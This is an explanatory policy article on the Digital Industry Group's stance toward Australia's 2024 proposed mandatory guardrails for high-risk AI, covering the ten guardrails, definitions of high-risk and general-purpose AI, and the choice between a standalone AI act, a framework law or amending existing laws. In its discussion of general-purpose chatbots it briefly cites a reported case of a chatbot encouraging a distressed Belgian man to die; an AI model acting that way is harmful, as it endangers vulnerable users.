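# DIGI's position on Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI

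## DIGI and the 2024 proposal for mandatory AI guardrails

The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI) is a non-profit association that represents online platforms and other digital companies in Australia, including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten binding obligations, which it called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that build or use high-risk artificial intelligence (AI), and asked for public comment. Much of the debate that followed was about which AI counts as high-risk and whether the obligations belonged in a new law or in existing ones. DIGI wanted the government to look to existing law first. The government now relies on existing protections and regulators. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes this approach.

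### DIGI and its members

DIGI lobbies mostly through written submissions to government inquiries. It also writes and runs industry codes of conduct, some of which are legally binding. DIGI (2024) told a review of the Online Safety Act 2021 that it had led the drafting of codes under the act with Communications Alliance, a telecommunications industry body, and that the work took 21 months and involved more than 285 industry participants. Six of the codes were in force by July 2024. They require social media services, search engines, app stores, internet providers and others to deal with the most seriously harmful material online.

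Other codes are voluntary. DIGI administers the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation, whose signatories in September 2025 included Adobe and Redbubble, which are not DIGI members (DIGI, 2025). It also launched a code on online scams in 2024. DIGI has some power to enforce the voluntary codes. It removed the social media company X from the misinformation code after X left users with no way to report political misinformation, as Information Age's *X suspended by Australian tech lobby over unpaid fees* (2025) recounts. DIGI therefore had experience running both voluntary and binding codes when it considered which kind of rules should apply to AI.

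DIGI's membership has changed slightly since its July 2024 submission, which listed thirteen companies: Apple, Discord, eBay, Google, Linktree, Meta, Microsoft, Snap, Spotify, TikTok, Twitch, X and Yahoo. Fourteen months later, in a letter to the Department of Home Affairs about cyber security, DIGI (2025) added HelloFresh and Pinterest to the list and dropped Linktree and X. DIGI (2026) repeated the updated list in a June 2026 letter on cultural policy.

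On the available record, neither departure was related to AI. Linktree, an Australian company, reduced its role to supporting DIGI's work on codes and was off the online member list by 16 August 2024, before the guardrails proposal came out. DIGI suspended X in June 2025 over unpaid fees. X told Information Age that it was a paid-up member, and DIGI later confirmed that it had received the money but did not say whether X would return.

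DIGI calls the companies on these lists "founding members", but the label is not a reliable guide to who founded DIGI. DIGI (2023) used it for a list of nine companies that did not include Microsoft, and Microsoft appeared under the same label the following year.

For the guardrails proposal, the most important difference among DIGI's members is whether they build general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use or adapt for many purposes. An Australian Senate committee that held an inquiry into AI in 2024 named Google, Meta and Amazon as developers of such models in *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of its final report. Google and Meta are DIGI members. Amazon is not, but its subsidiary Twitch is. Microsoft and Apple, which are also members, train their own models. Most of the remaining members, such as eBay, Spotify and Discord, are better known for using AI in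 their products. DIGI therefore speaks for both developers and deployers of AI systems, two groups that the proposal distinguishes throughout.

These companies also make submissions separately from DIGI. The Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* lists separate entries for DIGI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the same Senate inquiry. DIGI's position is at most one that its members share, and any of them may have gone further on its own.

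### From discussion paper to proposals paper

The proposal took more than a year to develop. On 1 June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources ("the Department") opened a consultation on a discussion paper called *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. In *Submission*, written for the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, Floreani (2023) noted that the Department wanted views on everything from regulation and technical standards to business practices. The Department received 510 submissions and published 447.

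The government released its interim response on 17 January 2024, according to *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The government accepted that existing law did not do enough to prevent harm from AI, and said it would consider binding obligations for high-risk systems while leaving low-risk uses largely alone. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, attributed the change to public demand for stronger guardrails, according to iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*.

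The interim response also reported disagreement over how to regulate. Industry groups generally preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance from regulators, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI act.

In February 2024 the minister set up a temporary group of experts in law, ethics and technology to advise on how to define high risk, which obligations to impose and how to make them legally binding. On 5 September 2024, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs submission*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released its proposals paper on the mandatory guardrails, under the same main title as the 2023 discussion paper.

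The Department argued that Australia needed to act because it had few rules for how companies build AI and prepare it for use, in contrast to gene technology or nuclear technology. Most existing law applies after someone has suffered harm. Much of it also assumes that a human made the decision, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for a decision by an AI system. The Department wanted duties that apply before people encounter the system and that fit with foreign rules where possible. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved that March, and to a bill then before the Canadian parliament.

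### The ten guardrails

The obligations would fall on developers and deployers alike. If a software company trains a system that ranks job applicants and a retailer uses it to hire staff, the software company is the developer and the retailer the deployer, and each would have to meet the guardrails as far as they concern its part of the work. In plain words, the ten would require an organisation to:

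1. set up and publish an accountability process, covering governance, staff capability and a strategy for complying with the law;
2. run a risk management process that identifies risks and reduces them;
3. protect the AI system, and manage the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the model or system, and monitor it once it is in use;
5. make sure that a human can control the system or step in;
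6. tell users when AI makes decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI and when AI has generated what they see;
7. give people whom the system affects a way to challenge its use or its results;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain, so that they can deal with risks too;
9. keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance;
10. carry out conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a system meets the guardrails, and certify the result.

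A careful company might do several of these anyway. The eighth would probably have been a greater burden on the DIGI members that build models. In the Senate inquiry, senators asked Google and Meta in detail what data they had used to train their models. Meta confirmed that it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not answer questions about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp. When senators gave Google a list of 28 of its products and asked which had supplied user data for training, Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data and referred them to its privacy policy. The guardrail would have given businesses that build on the two companies' models a legal claim to some information about the training data, but would not have forced either company to publish the data itself.

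### Two kinds of high-risk AI

The guardrails would not apply to all AI. The Department gave parcel delivery, weather monitoring and traffic management as examples of uses that should continue without new duties. A system could be covered in one of two ways.

Under one route, a system would count as high-risk if its intended or foreseeable uses could do serious enough harm. The Department proposed principles for judging this, which cover harm to a person's rights, health, safety or legal position, harm to groups and to society at large, and how severe and widespread the harm would be. They are meant for cases like the applicant-ranking system above.

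The other route depends on what a model can do, whatever its maker intends. It covers general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, the examples given in the law firm Sparke Helmore's summary of the proposal. The reasoning is that nobody can list in advance every use of such adaptable models, so a test based on foreseeable uses would miss some of the risk. This route had the larger consequences for DIGI's members, since it could put a developer such as Google or Meta under the guardrails before any customer had used its model in a risky way. The breadth of the category became one of the main disputes.

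### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The Department left the legal form open and described three options.

| Option | What parliament would do | Where the guardrails would sit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain-specific approach | Amend existing laws sector by sector | In each amended law separately |
| 2. Framework approach | Pass a framework law and amend existing laws to match | Defined once in the framework law, applied through the existing laws |
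| 3. Whole-of-economy approach | Pass a standalone AI act | In one new act that covers every sector |

In practice, the options differ in how much the guardrails could vary between fields. Under the first option, the guardrails for a medical device and those for a consumer loan could have different wording and start dates. A framework law would set common definitions but still work through existing laws. A standalone act would apply directly across the economy, alongside each sector's existing laws, and its critics warned of duplication because of that overlap.

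The government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard together with the paper, as Scimex's *Expert Reaction* reported the same day. The standard sets out ten voluntary guardrails for organisations, nine of them close to the proposed mandatory ones. According to a Tech Council of Australia briefing, it draws on the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Department recommended that businesses use it to prepare for binding rules.

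### DIGI's submission

The consultation closed on 4 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*. Organisations had about four weeks to respond to a paper of more than sixty pages. Over 300 did so, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*, and most agreed to have their responses published.

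DIGI's submission may well have been published, but neither the landing page of the Department's consultation hub nor a web search produced a copy. Its date, signatory, length and answers to the Department's questions are therefore unknown. DIGI's views on AI regulation have to be drawn from its other papers, some of which are better evidence than others.

DIGI's closest statement on the proposal is its submission to the Senate inquiry. The committee quoted DIGI as saying that "many uses of AI systems in Australia are already subject to regulatory frameworks", and reported that DIGI urged the government to consider clarifying and strengthening those frameworks before enacting any AI-specific law. This position stops short of opposing an AI act outright. The submission is probably older than the proposals paper. It is number 155 in the inquiry's list, and the Department's submission, number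 160, seems to have been written while the voluntary standard was still being prepared. If so, DIGI was commenting on the idea of AI legislation before it had seen the ten guardrails or the three options.

The July 2024 submission on the Online Safety Act has a definite date and is much fuller, at 34 pages, signed by Jennifer Duxbury, DIGI's director of policy, regulatory affairs and research. Duxbury argued that rules should be proportionate to risk, exclude low-risk services, and not depend on a particular technology. She also wanted a single set of common requirements to replace the overlapping codes and standards for online services. The submission sets out DIGI's views on how to regulate its members two months before the guardrails appeared, but it concerns a different statute. The September 2025 paper on cyber security is less relevant still, and relates to AI only through its general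 support for less regulatory overlap and for rules that match those of other countries.

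## Which AI systems should count as high-risk

A company's duties under the guardrails would depend on how the government defined high-risk AI. DIGI's known views on regulation suggest it would favour a narrow definition, but it did not propose one in the available papers.

### Judging a use by its possible harms

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed six principles for deciding whether a use of AI is high-risk. Five of them describe harms that an organisation would have to consider:

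- (a) unjustified harm to a person's human rights, under Australian law or Australia's international obligations;
- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- (c) adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person;
- (d) harm to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups;
- (e) harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law.

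Principle (f) covers how severe and widespread those harms would be. To judge this, an organisation might consider who would be harmed, how many people and how badly, how likely the harm is, and how well any safeguards work.

Organisations would apply the principles themselves and weigh them together. The Department set no score or cut-off, so two companies could honestly assess the same product and reach different results. Counting safeguards in the assessment would also let a company argue that its precautions had lowered the risk enough to exempt its system from the rules that would make those precautions compulsory.

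Principle (a) also refers to international obligations because Australia has no federal charter of rights and its federal human rights legislation deals mostly with discrimination. Principle (c) follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Department was thinking particularly of decisions that people cannot reasonably opt out of, such as those about housing, finance and other essential services.

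### Principles or a list

The main alternative was a fixed list of high-risk uses, as in the EU's AI Act and the Canadian bill. The Department summarised the uses on those two lists under nine headings, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. A list is easier to follow, because a company only has to look up what its product does. It can also group low-risk uses with high-risk ones. Software that judges CVs and software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records both belong under employment, but only the first is likely to do serious harm. The EU deals with this by exempting some AI, such as systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment.

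The Department preferred principles, partly because they could accommodate sudden changes in the technology, but it did not rule out a list and asked which uses one should include.

Opinion on this did not divide neatly between industry and its critics. AusPayNet, the payments industry body, generally supported the principles-driven approach in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. Per Capita, a think tank that wanted a dedicated AI regulator, used its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) to ask the government to list the high-risk settings. Dickinson (2024) reports in *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* that the Senate committee on AI later recommended a law on high-risk uses together with a "non-exhaustive list". A company whose product is on such a list knows that the law applies, but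 any other company still has to work through the general test.

### General-purpose models

The Department proposed to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose AI model, without assessing each one against the principles. It took most of its definition of such models from Canada, where the government had proposed obligations for all of them. The EU's AI Act sets some duties for all general-purpose models and more for those that pose what it calls systemic risk, because of their reach or their possible effects on areas such as public health and security.

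The proposals paper was inconsistent about which models the Australian category should cover. The Department first wrote that the category related only to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but eleven pages later it proposed to cover every model that met its definition. That would include a small language model that anyone can download and run on a laptop, because it is adaptable to many purposes, although few people would call it advanced. The Department did ask whether to use some other indicator, such as the advice of a scientific panel or the amount of computation used to train a model, and gave thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations as examples. A threshold of that kind would exclude small models but still cover the largest models from companies such as Google and Meta.

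Others also found problems with the category. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* made no specific recommendations but asked for more clarity, quoting a sentence in which the Department explained general-purpose "models" as a kind of AI "system". Elsewhere, the proposals paper distinguishes the two, treating GPT-4 as a model and the ChatGPT app built around it as a system. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a submission apparently from the advocacy group Good Ancestors Policy, welcomed the Department's attention to catastrophic harm but warned that a single set of guardrails for all models, developers and deployers could regulate some too heavily and others too lightly.

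The Senate committee wanted its list of high-risk AI to explicitly include general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’* reported that AI tools from OpenAI and from DIGI's members Meta and Google would all count as high-risk as a result.

### Dividing the duties between developer and deployer

The Department wanted to assign each duty for a high-risk system to whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, considering who had the necessary information and who could change the system. For example, if a retailer buys a hiring tool, the developer would have to deal with problems in the training data, because the retailer cannot inspect it. The retailer would have to deal with problems that arise in use, because it knows how its managers use the tool's scores.

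Developers of general-purpose models would be responsible for the risks of every client use they could foresee, while each client would assess only its own use. Developers would also have to test their models for dangerous capabilities by trying to provoke bad behaviour.

The boundary between developer and deployer was unsettled. The Department's draft defines a developer as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. Taken literally, this definition includes an online shop that adapts a bought-in model to answer questions about its own products. The EU sets a higher threshold, under which a deployer takes on the developer's role if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it. The Department asked how much adaptation it should allow.

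How a company releases its model also matters. A developer keeps control of a model that customers use through its own servers, but if it publishes the model for download, others can change it without asking. The Department asked what duties should apply to such open-source models, and how to stop companies from calling a model open merely to avoid regulation.

DIGI's view on how to divide duties between AI developers and deployers is not on record. Its members that build models would benefit if more of the duties fell on deployers, while those that mainly buy in AI would benefit if more fell on developers. To take a detailed position, DIGI would have had to resolve that conflict or avoid it.

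### What DIGI's evidence implies for the definition

DIGI's evidence to the Senate inquiry concerned regulation as a whole and put existing law ahead of any AI-specific law. Two opposition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, cited this evidence in their *Dissenting report*, alongside the views of the Financial Services Council, which did not want red tape to burden the AI industry unduly, and the Governance Institute of Australia, which pointed to company, privacy and consumer law.

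DIGI's argument suggests considering whether another law already deals with the harm, which the six principles leave out, although it does not establish which AI is high-risk. A medical device that uses AI can injure people, so principle (b) favours treating it as high-risk, but it also has to pass safety checks before sale under the rules for therapeutic goods. Someone who accepted DIGI's argument could reasonably say that the guardrails should apply only where such rules are missing or too weak. The Department instead intended the guardrails to apply in addition to existing obligations.

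DIGI called for risk-based, technology-neutral rules in its July 2024 submission on online safety, which is the nearest evidence of its views on the threshold of harm and on general-purpose models. The same reasoning would count against placing every general-purpose model under the guardrails, since that category is based on the type of technology rather than how people use it. But DIGI was writing about another statute, and may have answered differently when asked about AI.

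### Three systems under the proposed test

The following examples are an illustration of how the test could work. They are not DIGI's arguments.

**A tool that ranks job applicants.** Principle (a) applies because the tool could discriminate. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring program that favoured men over women. Principle (c) applies because losing the chance of a job is a significant effect, and (d) applies if the tool marks down a whole group. For (f), an assessor would consider how many people apply and how likely bias is. The tool would probably count as high-risk, as the Department found for a similar tool, an automated service that "makes a determination" of whether someone is suitable for a job.

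Under that wording, a supplier could argue that its tool determines nothing, because it only ranks applications and a recruiter makes the choice. But if the recruiter has 500 applications and reads only the top 20, the tool has in effect rejected the other 480. The principles concern effects on people, so they would probably still cover the tool, while a list that exempts preparatory work might not. Microsoft, a DIGI member, has a direct interest in the answer because it owns LinkedIn, which sells recruitment tools.

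A platform's content recommender, the software that chooses which videos or posts each user sees, seldom affects anyone's legal position, so principle (c) has little bearing. Principle (b) may apply if the recommendations damage a user's mental health. The strongest ground for classifying the recommender as high-risk is (e), because the Department gave social media algorithms that push racist and misogynistic content at young people as an example of harm to society. The result also depends on (f). One recommendation does little harm, but a large platform makes an enormous number of them, and the Department did not explain how to weigh small effects on many people against serious effects on a few.

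A list would not necessarily settle which systems are high-risk. The Department's summary of foreign lists can be read to include any system that "can influence" how people vote, and a recommender that selects political news plainly can. The EU's wording is narrower and covers systems "intended to be used" for that purpose, which would leave out most recommenders. The choice between those phrases could determine whether Meta and TikTok had to provide for human control of their feeds, let people challenge the results and certify compliance. The stakes for them are high. DIGI's June 2026 letter on cultural policy said of highly personalised services that user choice and relevance are "foundational to their business model". DIGI was objecting there to quotas for local content, and did not discuss whether recommenders are high-risk AI.

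If the test looked only at uses, a general-purpose chatbot that drafts emails would probably be low-risk. But the same chatbot can give a distressed person dangerous advice, and the Department cited the reported suicide of a Belgian man whom a chatbot had encouraged to die. An assessor would therefore have to decide which conversations were foreseeable and how well the developer's safeguards worked. Under the Department's proposal for general-purpose AI, the guardrails would apply to the underlying model from the start, regardless of that assessment, because the model can serve many purposes.

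The duties of a business that uses such a model for something harmless are less clear. The Department gave parcel delivery as an example of a low-risk field. If a courier company uses a general-purpose model in a chatbot that tells customers where their parcels are, the use is low-risk but the model is high-risk by definition. The definition alone does not establish whether the courier has duties as a deployer. For DIGI members that add other companies' models to their products, this question might matter more than the developer's duties.

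### Whether the definition should be narrower

The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, argued for a narrower scope. Its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported clear, risk-based rules flexible enough for the industry to grow, and a "whitelist" of exempt uses such as cyber security. The association reportedly also wanted a short, regularly reviewed list of high-risk uses and a threshold of clear and imminent harm.

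A short list would help smaller firms, which could find out whether the law applied to them without paying for a legal assessment. Regular reviews would partly answer the objection that lists go out of date. The threshold is harder to defend. "Imminent" suits a failing safety system in a car or a hospital but not the job applicant tool, because bias in hiring builds up over many decisions and may be visible only in statistics collected afterwards. A strict reading would therefore exclude one of the Department's clearest examples of high-risk AI, and probably content recommenders as well.

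Outside industry, the Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) concentrated on the definition of high-risk AI and the choice of legal instrument. The commission is the government's independent adviser on economic, social and environmental policy.

The consumer organisation CHOICE wanted the rules to go further. In its response to the Department, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it asked for a risk framework grounded in ethical principles, guardrails that covered the whole AI supply chain, and a ban on uses with unacceptable risks. The ban would add a category above high-risk, and products in it would be prohibited even if they met all ten guardrails. The Department had asked whether Australia needed such a category, and noted that the EU prohibits some uses, including AI that manipulates people's decisions through subliminal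 or deceptive techniques.

In their submission, Angus, Bailo, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) challenged the premise that existing law is mostly sufficient, agreeing with the government that Australia's laws, and its systems for enforcing them, were not fit for purpose. This is a stronger objection to DIGI's position than a demand for more rules, because it concerns whether the existing rules work. For example, a woman whom a hiring tool unfairly rejects already has a claim under anti-discrimination law. But to pursue it she has to know that a tool assessed her and show how it treated her, and she may be unable to do either. The guardrails on disclosure and record-keeping would help her do both, but only if the definition of high-risk AI covered the tool.

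DIGI is not known to have replied to CHOICE or to Angus and colleagues. In its Senate evidence, however, DIGI asked the government to consider strengthening existing law as well as clarifying it, which partly answers them. For instance, if parliament gave rejected applicants a right to an explanation under anti-discrimination law, a narrow definition of high-risk AI would harm them less. Without such changes, the fact that a law already applies to a use of AI is a weak reason to leave that use outside the guardrails.

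## A voluntary standard, a new AI act or changes to existing law

The September 2024 package left open the definition of high-risk AI, whether companies would follow the guardrails before any law required it, and which law should eventually require it. DIGI has no known view on whether companies would comply voluntarily, and its view on which law to use is only partly documented. The government later moved towards what *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) calls a series of obligations, each with its own timetable.

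### How the voluntary standard works

Any organisation can adopt the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, whether or not its use of AI is high-risk, and there is no penalty for following only part of it or none of it. The first version was mainly for deployers, as the Tech Council of Australia told its members.

A retailer that buys a hiring tool would follow the standard by using the purchase contract to ask the supplier for test results and information about the training data. This works if the supplier wants the sale enough to agree. A small business that buys from Microsoft or Google has little bargaining power, so the binding version of the same guardrail would have helped it more.

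Only the tenth guardrail differs much between the voluntary standard and the proposed mandatory set. The voluntary version is about consulting the people a system affects and considering their needs, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness, while the mandatory version is a conformity assessment. A company can therefore judge for itself whether it meets the voluntary standard, but under the binding rules it would have had to demonstrate and certify that it complied.

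The government wanted companies to start with the standard because legislation would take time. Its announcement, which Scimex carried, said the standard would give businesses certainty ahead of the mandatory guardrails and let those with high-risk uses start adopting best practice. The government also promised to update the standard as practice changed, in step with the EU, Japan, Singapore and the United States. Companies that expected the law to cover them had a good reason to start early, since little of the work would be wasted. That reason was weak for companies that doubted the law would ever come, and careless companies had the least incentive to volunteer.

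The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released newer advice, *Guidance for AI Adoption*, in October 2025, according to a news item listed beside Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee* (2024). The guidance has six practices in place of the earlier ten guardrails. They cover much the same topics: accountability, understanding a system's effects, managing risk, sharing information, testing and monitoring, and human control.

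In practice, this guidance has replaced the voluntary standard, but it is less clear whether the Department of Industry, Science and Resources has formally withdrawn the standard. The Department's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* (2025), which explains its own use of AI, follows the six practices, but the April 2026 version also still linked to the voluntary standard. The newer guidance is the sensible choice for a business starting now.

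### DIGI on standards

DIGI is not known to have said whether the voluntary standard should come before binding rules or replace them. Its own codes might suggest that it prefers voluntary rules, but it has supported mandatory ones in other submissions, including common requirements for online services in July 2024.

DIGI has also accepted binding rules for smart devices. In a September 2025 paper on cyber security, it said it had long supported the first three principles of ETSI EN 303 645, a European technical standard that Australia has partly made compulsory. Manufacturers must avoid universal default passwords, provide a way to report security flaws and state how long they will supply updates. This suggests DIGI may not want every AI standard to stay voluntary.

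DIGI took a clearer position on international standards in the same paper, arguing that compatible rules across borders reduce compliance costs and that mismatched ones can obstruct trade, which matters to Australia because it imports much of its technology. It wanted Australia to stay involved in developing international standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The voluntary standard fits this preference well because it draws on ISO/IEC 42001, although DIGI was not writing about AI.

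DIGI is less keen on importing foreign law. In December 2024, when the Treasury was considering a ban on unfair trading practices, DIGI (2024) told it not to adopt concepts from EU consumer law that had no precedent in Australia. It gave the example of conduct that "unreasonably distorts" a consumer's decisions, and pointed out that the EU directive comes with 121 pages of guidance. The two positions are compatible if the concern is cost, because a shared technical standard saves a global company work, while courts may take years to settle the meaning of an unfamiliar legal term.

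### A deepfake under existing law

DIGI argues that existing law already covers many uses of AI. One way to test this is with an example of harm. Suppose a man uses an image generator to turn a colleague's holiday photo into a sexual image and posts it on social media.

Sharing sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent is already illegal under an offence Parliament created in 2024. The Online Safety Act also covers altered intimate images, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, can order their removal, normally within 24 hours.

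Platforms also have duties under existing online safety rules. In its response to the guardrails proposal, eSafety (2024) listed industry codes and standards that bind eight sections of the online industry, and the Basic Online Safety Expectations, under which eSafety can compel some services to report on what they do. It said these already address generative AI. DIGI had made the same point in more detail three months earlier. It noted that the code for search engines covered their AI features, that a standard for websites and apps had a category for "high impact" generative AI, and that the minister had added expectations about generative AI and recommender systems.

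A new AI act would mostly duplicate the platform's existing duties. If it covered the platform's AI systems, the company might have to document its risk management twice and report to two regulators about the same software.

Existing law is harder to apply to the company that built the image generator. The codes DIGI helped write cover the most serious material, which Australian classification rules would ban outright, and a sexual image of an adult may not be in that class. The criminal offence applies to the man who shared the image, and a removal order comes after other people have seen it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Online Safety Act Review* (2024), a submission to the same review as DIGI's, makes the same general point about existing law.

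The guardrails would have helped here if the generator counted as high-risk, because its developer would have had to test whether it undresses people in photos, reduce that risk before release, and label its images as AI-generated. A label would do little for the woman in this case, since a sexual image can humiliate her even when everyone knows it is fake. A label would help more with a deepfake of a celebrity recommending a fraudulent investment.

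Parliament could fill this gap without an AI act by adding a duty to the Online Safety Act. DIGI would probably have objected to a duty on all generative AI. Its July 2024 submission acknowledged that people use the technology to make harmful deepfakes, but warned against discouraging uses such as Microsoft's, which was moderating content on Microsoft Start with GPT-4. A duty on any service that lets users make sexual images of real people without their consent would largely meet that objection because it is defined by the harm, and it would still cover the image generator.

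A digital duty of care is a broader alternative. By July 2026, the government had included it among its AI safety priorities, according to *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026). DIGI had opposed the idea in 2024, arguing that common standards would be easier to enforce because a regulator relying on a duty of care would have to show that a lack of care had injured users.

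### Option 1: amending laws one at a time

The main attraction of the domain-specific approach is that parliament can fix a law where it is weak and leave enforcement to a regulator that knows the field. To address the deepfake, parliament would amend the Online Safety Act and eSafety would enforce the change with its existing powers and staff, so companies would not have to deal with a new agency.

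Others besides DIGI support this approach. Capital Brief's *Australia doesn't need sweeping new AI laws, IBM says* reports that IBM executive Christina Montgomery urged Australia to rely on existing rules. The Productivity Commission later recommended AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into harnessing data and digital technologies*.

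The sector-by-sector approach is weakest on general-purpose AI, because the same model can write job advertisements, answer medical questions and produce sexual images. Its developer might face three differently worded duties to test it, or none if each ministry assumes another has imposed one.

Another problem with a sector-by-sector approach is that it could take many years if each proposed amendment has to wait for another review. In its December 2024 submission, DIGI wanted the Treasury to let the review of the Privacy Act lead on data practices. Nine months later, DIGI complained that the scope and timing of the next round of privacy reform were still unknown.

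DIGI is not known to have chosen among the three options, but its evidence to the Senate inquiry is closest to changing existing law, because it accepted that existing law might need strengthening. Digital Watch's *Tech industry calls for AI-friendly rules in Australia*, an undated report, goes further and says DIGI argued that existing rules are enough and that rushed laws could hamper innovation. The Senate evidence is the better guide because the committee quoted DIGI directly.

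DIGI gave fuller reasons in the December 2024 submission, which is about consumer law but raises a similar choice. DIGI doubted that there was a gap to fill and asked the Treasury to review all the relevant laws first. It cited a comparison by the law firm Clayton Utz, which found that Australian consumer law could already deal with most, if not all, of 31 practices that the EU bans. DIGI also warned of double jeopardy, where a business might pay several penalties for the same conduct. The maximum penalty under Australian consumer law is at least A$50 million.

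The government could make the same kind of comparison for each guardrail, checking which act already requires it, who must comply and at what stage. In the deepfake case, it would probably find that existing law covers the platform's duties well but not the developer's duty to test. DIGI's method is therefore a reasonable way to begin, but it can also produce evidence for new rules.

### Option 2: a framework law

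The main advantage of a framework law is consistency between regulators. If a deepfake advertisement for a fake investment broke both consumer law and online safety rules, the two regulators would at least agree on who the developer was and what it should have done.

The strongest support for this option came from regulators. The Digital Platform Regulators Forum, or DP-REG, brings together the competition and consumer regulator, the media regulator, the eSafety Commissioner and the privacy regulator. It called Option 2 the most suitable of the three, on condition that the law set out broad common definitions, keep the burden on companies low and let each regulator use its own expertise to enforce the guardrails. It said regulators would also need more technical skill, fewer barriers to sharing information and a way to pass complaints to the right agency. In its own submission, the privacy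 regulator, the OAIC, broadly supported the content of the guardrails and a framework approach.

*Australian regulators, corporates warn against adoption of standalone AI law* (Cropp and Panichi, 2024) reported that the regulators had "rejected the need for specific new laws" on AI. The forum did oppose a standalone act, but the framework it preferred would itself be a new law about AI.

A framework law would have little effect until Parliament also amended each existing act, and an AI system that none of those acts covered would remain outside the guardrails. The common approach could also weaken in practice, since the forum wanted each regulator to keep its "own distinct lens".

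DIGI has no recorded view on a framework law. It might welcome the common definitions, which resemble the common requirements it wanted for online safety. It would find the regulators' discretion harder to accept. In July 2024 DIGI complained that the eSafety Commissioner's discretionary powers were not transparent or accountable enough, and asked parliament to define the harms within the Commissioner's remit.

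### Option 3: a standalone AI act

A standalone act could cover developers that no sector regulator supervises and uses of AI that nobody foresaw when the older laws passed. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended this option, as did the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), which represents phone and internet customers. ACCAN's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) described the act as a default baseline, with rules for particular fields where needed and an independent regulator to enforce it.

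The consumer groups wanted existing laws reformed even if Australia passed a new AI act. The Consumer Policy Research Centre called an AI act a step in the right direction but said that consumer and privacy law also needed reform (CPRC, 2024). In its *Submission to the DISR* for the earlier consultation on safe and responsible AI, CHOICE had asked the government to strengthen existing laws and to appoint an AI Commissioner with civil and criminal penalty powers and a digital ombudsman to decide complaints. DIGI also wanted better existing law, but the two groups disagreed with it about whether AI-specific regulation should wait for those improvements.

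DP-REG made three objections to a standalone act. It argued that a law written for one technology could quickly become outdated, and that a separate AI regulator might duplicate the work of existing ones, for example by requiring platforms to file separate transparency reports. The forum also thought consumers might not know when, how or whether they could complain to an AI regulator, because they may not know that a company had used AI.

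The duplication objection is the strongest, as the deepfake example shows for platforms. The third objection is weaker, because someone who does not know that AI was involved may also struggle to choose among four existing regulators, and the guardrail on telling people about AI decisions would help under any of the options.

In its submission to the Department, the Human Technology Institute, a research body at the University of Technology Sydney, treated technology neutrality as a default but argued that some laws are rightly specific to one technology. Australia's rules for gene technology are an example, and the Department had compared AI with that field. This is a good answer to DIGI if AI creates risks that general laws handle badly, as may be true of untested general-purpose models. It is less persuasive for a recommender system or a hiring tool, where the harm is not new and the main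 difficulty is proving it.

DIGI told the Treasury that it welcomed economy-wide approaches to consumer protection, with the same baseline online and offline, so it does not seem to object to broad laws as such. An AI act would also apply across the economy, but it would treat a decision made with AI differently from the same decision made without it.

### Where regulators and industry agreed

DIGI and DP-REG both preferred to work through existing law, partly because rules for a particular technology date quickly. Both also worried about regulatory overlap, but for different reasons. DIGI was concerned about compliance costs and repeated penalties, and it usually proposes fewer instruments and clearer limits on regulators. DP-REG also wanted to keep the burden on companies low, but it was mainly concerned with whether agencies could enforce the rules together and whether complaints would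 reach the right agency. It proposed more coordination and more capable regulators.

A later dispute, unrelated to AI, made the difference clear. In June 2025 DIGI's managing director, Sunita Bose, told *The Australian* that there were "persistent tensions between privacy and safety" in digital regulation, and cited the law setting a minimum age for social media. eSafety (2025) wrote to Bose that the remark was a particular concern, and copied the letter to the Privacy Commissioner, another member of the forum.

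DIGI's caution did not represent the whole industry. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which had taken part in the expert group that advised the government, welcomed the guardrails on the day the proposals paper came out and urged the government to adopt them before the next election. In its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024), the Australian Industry Group, an employers' association, worried about the burden on small and medium-sized companies.

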